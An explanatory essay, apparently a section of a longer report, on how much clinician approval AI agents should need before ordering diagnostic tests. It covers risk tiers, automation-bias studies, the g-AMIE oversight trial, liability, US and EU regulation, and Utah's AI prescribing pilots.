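| The agent orders alone | Only the agent, until someone takes the sample or runs the scan | The patient, or the staff who would do the test | The agent, unless the service assigns a clinician |

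These versions are typical, and a hospital could easily mix them. Moving from advice to drafted orders changes what happens when the clinician is busy. If the agent only gives advice, the clinician has to write the order, so no test is ordered if they do nothing. When the agent drafts the order, the clinician can send it with one click but may have to type an explanation to reject it.

Under a protocol, clinicians approve a rule once instead of each order. Laboratories already do something similar with "reflex testing", which the federal rules in eCFR's *Part 493—Laboratory Requirements* define as further testing that a laboratory requests automatically when a result meets criteria set in advance. For example, an abnormal TSH result can trigger a measurement of the thyroid hormone itself. However, an agent's protocol might depend on its interpretation of a conversation, which is much easier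 to get wrong than a numeric result.

If an agent orders a test without a clinician and the result is normal, I worry less about the follow-up than about the order itself. But an abnormal result needs someone who can examine and treat the patient, and a patient who hears nothing may assume that all is well.

### One patient at three levels of risk

In an invented example, a 64-year-old woman tells a clinic's agent that she is tired and losing weight. A blood count two weeks ago showed mild anaemia. The clinic's protocol lets the agent repeat the count without a clinician's signature, because the test costs little and the worst direct harm is usually a bruise. The result goes to both the agent and a named doctor.

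Her haemoglobin has fallen further, and the agent proposes an abdominal CT scan with contrast dye. Here the agent can only draft the order. Before signing it, a doctor checks her kidney function, any past reaction to the dye and whether she has had a recent scan. The doctor might also decide to order a colonoscopy first, since bowel bleeding is a common cause of anaemia at her age.

Suppose a doctor signs the order for a scan, and it shows a spot on the patient's liver. The agent may advise on a biopsy but not order one. A doctor who has examined the patient decides whether the result would change her treatment, checks whether she takes blood thinners, and explains the risk of bleeding. The specialist who would perform the biopsy can also refuse.

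The level of approval should depend on the patient as well as the test. A CT scan needs more thought if the patient might be pregnant, and a patient who is vomiting blood needs an ambulance, not a routine blood count. Cheap tests need limits too. The extra tests that models ordered in the *NEJM AI* cost study were mostly blood panels that a lenient protocol would allow, so a protocol should list the findings that justify each test.

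Risk levels let reviewers focus on the orders that most need review. Suppose an agent proposes 900 blood tests, 90 scans and 10 biopsies a week. At two minutes each, reviewing every order would take about 33 hours, while reviewing only the scans and biopsies would take a little over three. Even at ten minutes each, reviewing the scans and biopsies would take about 17 hours, half the original workload.

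### Checks before and after the order

Software can catch some bad orders before a clinician reviews them. A duplicate check searches the record for the same test within a period set for that test. Repeating a blood count after six hours makes sense for a patient who is bleeding, but haemoglobin A1c changes slowly, so a repeat after a few days is nearly always a mistake. A limit on the number of tests prevents an agent from requesting 20 blood tests at once. The limit should apply to the whole visit, or the agent could split one large order into several small ones.

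The agent should also give a reason for each test. A reviewer can assess a reason that names a possible result and how it would change the patient's care, but "to rule out other causes" is almost useless. The best stopping rule also considers whether a result would change care. However, a language model can write a plausible reason for nearly any test, so the probabilities that Bao and colleagues' decision agent saves would be a firmer basis for review.

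Reports of danger signs should bypass the approval queue. If a patient reports crushing chest pain, the software should alert a clinician and tell the patient to call an ambulance, rather than leave an ECG order waiting for a signature.

Too many warnings can make all of these checks ineffective. In a 2006 review in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were probably unhelpful, but clinicians who routinely dismiss warnings can easily dismiss an important one.

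A hospital should track which test orders reviewers reject. If they reject 30% of an agent's thyroid tests, someone should change the agent's prompt. If they reject almost nothing, either the agent is very good or the reviewers are approving orders without reading them. The hospital could find out which by adding deliberately bad draft orders to the queue, blocking them from reaching the laboratory, and counting how many the reviewers reject.

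Test results also need tracking. Casalino and colleagues (*Archives of Internal Medicine*, 2009) studied the records of 5,434 primary care patients and found that for 7.1% of clinically significant abnormal results, the practice had not told the patient or had not recorded doing so. An agent that orders more tests will produce more results to track, so each order needs a named recipient, and the software should alert a second person if nobody opens the result in time.

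### What happened when doctors reviewed AMIE's work

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a version of Google's AMIE that leaves every decision about a patient to a doctor. g-AMIE interviews the patient by text but is not allowed to give a diagnosis or recommend a test or treatment. A separate agent checks each reply for such advice and can rewrite it up to three times. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a note containing the history, likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor later reviews both alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges another consultation.

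Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same restrictions as g-AMIE, which they found unnatural. One doctor promised a patient blood work before anyone had approved it. More experienced doctors then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interviews, and independent doctors graded the notes before and after editing.

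The reviewing doctors approved g-AMIE's message in 56 of the 60 cases, often after editing it. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, and both groups of clinicians scored much lower. But the review did little to improve g-AMIE's work. Editing improved the diagnoses in only 4 cases and made them worse in 13. The reviewers saw a clinically important reason to edit the plan in half the cases, yet the edited plans were not significantly better than the originals. The independent doctors approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases, and when they disapproved, they usually objected to the editing.

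In one common edit, reviewers added an important investigation or sent the patient for more urgent care. A reviewer who has the full transcript can therefore correct omissions, which a reviewer who sees only a list of orders cannot do. These edits also suggest that review may increase testing, but the paper doesn't report how many tests the reviewers removed, so the net effect is unknown.

The transcript also helps reviewers notice findings missing from the note. In one case, g-AMIE's note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The note's reasoning was consistent, so a reviewer who read only the note could have missed the error. Such errors were about as common in g-AMIE's notes as in the clinicians', and Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected them.

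These results seriously challenge the idea that a doctor's review improves an agent's plan, but they are not conclusive. The reviewers were new to the task and could not contact the patient directly. Some of their edits shortened g-AMIE's long notes, which a grader might mark down even though a busy colleague might prefer the shorter version. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study can't establish whether the reviewers prevented rare but serious injuries, and 60 cases would be too few to find out.

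### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. The most relevant randomised evidence comes from a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Its 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers gave one group unmodified recommendations and inserted errors into the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases.

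Graders who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctor's differential diagnosis, use of evidence and proposed next steps. Doctors with unmodified advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the AI, though this was optional.

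The average probably understates the harm from wrong recommendations, because three of the second group's six cases came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered the second group's scores by about 28 points on the other three.

The trial is good evidence that training and a free choice don't prevent automation bias. It doesn't show that doctors would be better off without the AI, because every participant had access to it. In the Deep-DxSearch experiment described earlier, doctors were considerably more accurate with a model's help than without it. The Pakistani trial also used an old model and a very high error rate. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but a reviewer who has approved 200 good orders in a row may be less likely to notice the next bad one.

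Clinicians may find it even easier to approve a test than to accept a diagnosis, because an extra blood test usually looks harmless, while a wrong diagnosis can be noticeable. One remedy is for the reviewer to write down a diagnosis and the next test before opening the agent's draft. This would take too long for every blood count but seems reasonable before a biopsy.

### The reviewer's legal risk

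A doctor who rejects an agent's order also leaves a record of the disagreement. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which mock juries considered malpractice cases against radiologists. When the AI had flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in a case about a brain bleed and 78.7% in a case about lung cancer. Fewer jurors did so when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

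Both patients had been terribly harmed by a real miss, so many jurors would probably have blamed the radiologist whatever the AI had said. The experiments were also about reading scans, not approving tests, but the incentive is similar. A lawyer can point to a rejected order if the patient turns out to have cancer, while a patient is much less likely to sue over an unnecessary scan that the doctor approved. Michael Bernstein, the lead author, told Bettelheim that he worries about doctors ordering extra scans and examinations to protect themselves. If doctors approve orders for the same reason, requiring their approval would be least effective against the tests that most need review, which are those that probably won't help but might.

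Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. A hospital that tracks rejected orders would have similar figures on its own agent's errors, which could protect its doctors in lawsuits and improve the agent.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for stronger protection for clinicians, through state and federal laws that would shield them from liability when AI products harm patients. It has also proposed dividing responsibility among doctors, developers and healthcare organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Protecting doctors seems fair when they could not have detected the fault, but a shield that covered every approved order would remove one of their reasons to read an order before approving it.

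### Who may order a test in the United States

Federal rules, reproduced in CDC's *Addendum S*, require a laboratory to have a written or electronic request from an "authorized person" before it tests a patient's sample. A laboratory may accept a spoken request if it seeks written or electronic authorisation within 30 days. The eCFR defines an authorised person as an individual whom state law allows to order tests, receive results, or both.

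Who can order medical tests varies by state. Doctors can order them in every state, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants generally can too, sometimes under a doctor's supervision. Some states also let patients order their own tests, and Arizona has allowed this for any laboratory test since 2015.

An AI agent is not an individual in the ordinary sense, so it probably can't be the authorised person. A clinician can sign its orders or approve a standing order, which covers a specified test in advance. Laboratories should have written policies on which tests standing orders may cover and how often someone must reconfirm them. In a state like Arizona, where patients can order tests themselves, an agent could also advise a patient who then places the order. That would satisfy the laboratory rule without involving a clinician, but might leave only the patient to act on the result.

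The federal laboratory rules don't cover scans. State law and insurers' requirements matter more for scans, and Medicare generally pays for one only if the practitioner treating the patient ordered it.

### When the agent counts as a medical device

Whether an agent's order is valid is a separate question from whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the agent as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

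1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG tracing.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to one.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance is not legally binding. It is more permissive than the 2022 version, under which software had to offer more than one option. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In one example, which is close to a diagnostic agent, the software produces a differential diagnosis from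 symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and a clinician reviews, revises and finalises it.

An agent that advises or drafts orders could therefore avoid device regulation. The CITI Program, a training organisation, lists order sets that follow guidelines among the usual examples of decision support. However, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a version issued three weeks earlier, notes that software is a device if its recommendations need an immediate response. Many agents in emergency departments would therefore probably be devices, even if a doctor signed every order. An agent that orders tests without clinician review would almost certainly be one too, because it could not meet the third and fourth conditions. The FDA also continues to apply its existing device policies to software for patients.

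The fourth condition concerns whether a clinician can review the recommendation, but the Pakistani trial suggests that many won't do so properly. Cooley criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with only a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That criticism is reasonable, but the newer evidence supports the FDA's concern.

European Union law is stricter about decision support. Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions generally falls into at least the second-lowest of four risk classes, so an outside body must assess it before sale, even if a doctor reviews each recommendation. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias and override the system, but those duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

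### The case for more autonomy

Approval takes clinicians' time, which many patients already struggle to get. Brodeur and colleagues describe a worsening shortage of primary care doctors in almost every country. In their AMIE study, the doctor who watched each chat also spoke to the patient afterwards, and another clinician then saw the patient at the appointment. This was a sensible way to test safety, but it took more clinical time than an ordinary visit.

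Other services have tried supervision that takes less of a doctor's time. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat agent from the health company Alan, whose replies a general practitioner must rate within 15 minutes. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases afterwards took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. If that reduction held in a clinic, the same doctors could handle roughly two-thirds more patients. However, reviewers found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE wrote so much.

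Waiting for approval can also harm patients. If an agent like AMIE could order a basic blood test when it interviewed patients before their appointments, the result might be ready by the time they saw the doctor, and some patients would avoid a second visit. The g-AMIE results strengthen this argument, because a delay is hard to justify if the review doesn't improve the plan.

The argument for letting agents order tests without prior approval is strongest for cheap tests with clear triggers, in clinics where someone will act on the results. It is weaker for people who have no doctor, even though they have the most to gain from easier access. An agent could find that such a patient is severely anaemic, but the patient would still need someone to find the cause and treat it. A trial could help settle this by randomly assigning low-risk orders to clinician approval beforehand or review afterwards,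 then comparing unnecessary tests, missed diseases and delays.

### Utah's prescribing programmes

As of early December 2026, no live service that lets AI order diagnostic tests without a clinician seems to have made the news, though a small pilot could easily go unnoticed. The closest examples are two prescription programmes in Utah. One began automating refills in early 2026, and Scripps News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the programme started a debate about whether AI is ready for tasks that only doctors could previously perform. A refill continues an existing treatment, so it requires less judgement than choosing a first test for a new symptom.

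The other programme goes further. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (October 2026) described a one-year pilot for people with mild or moderate acne. Patients scan their faces with an app from the company Nolla Health and fill in a medical history. The AI rates the acne and picks from eight approved topical treatments. Doctors review the first 100 prescriptions before they reach a pharmacy. The AI sends the next 400 directly to the pharmacy, and a doctor reviews them each week. After that, a doctor reviews at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

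Reducing supervision in stages is a good model for test orders, but the samples are small. If doctors found no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they found none in 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. That may be acceptable for a cream whose side effects, according to Nolla's chief executive, are limited to irritation or dryness, but it would be far too high for biopsies.

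Tests would also need faster follow-up than the pilot's monthly review, which may be soon enough to notice a poor choice of acne cream. A dangerously high potassium level can stop the heart within hours, so a clinician would have to be on call for test results from the first day.
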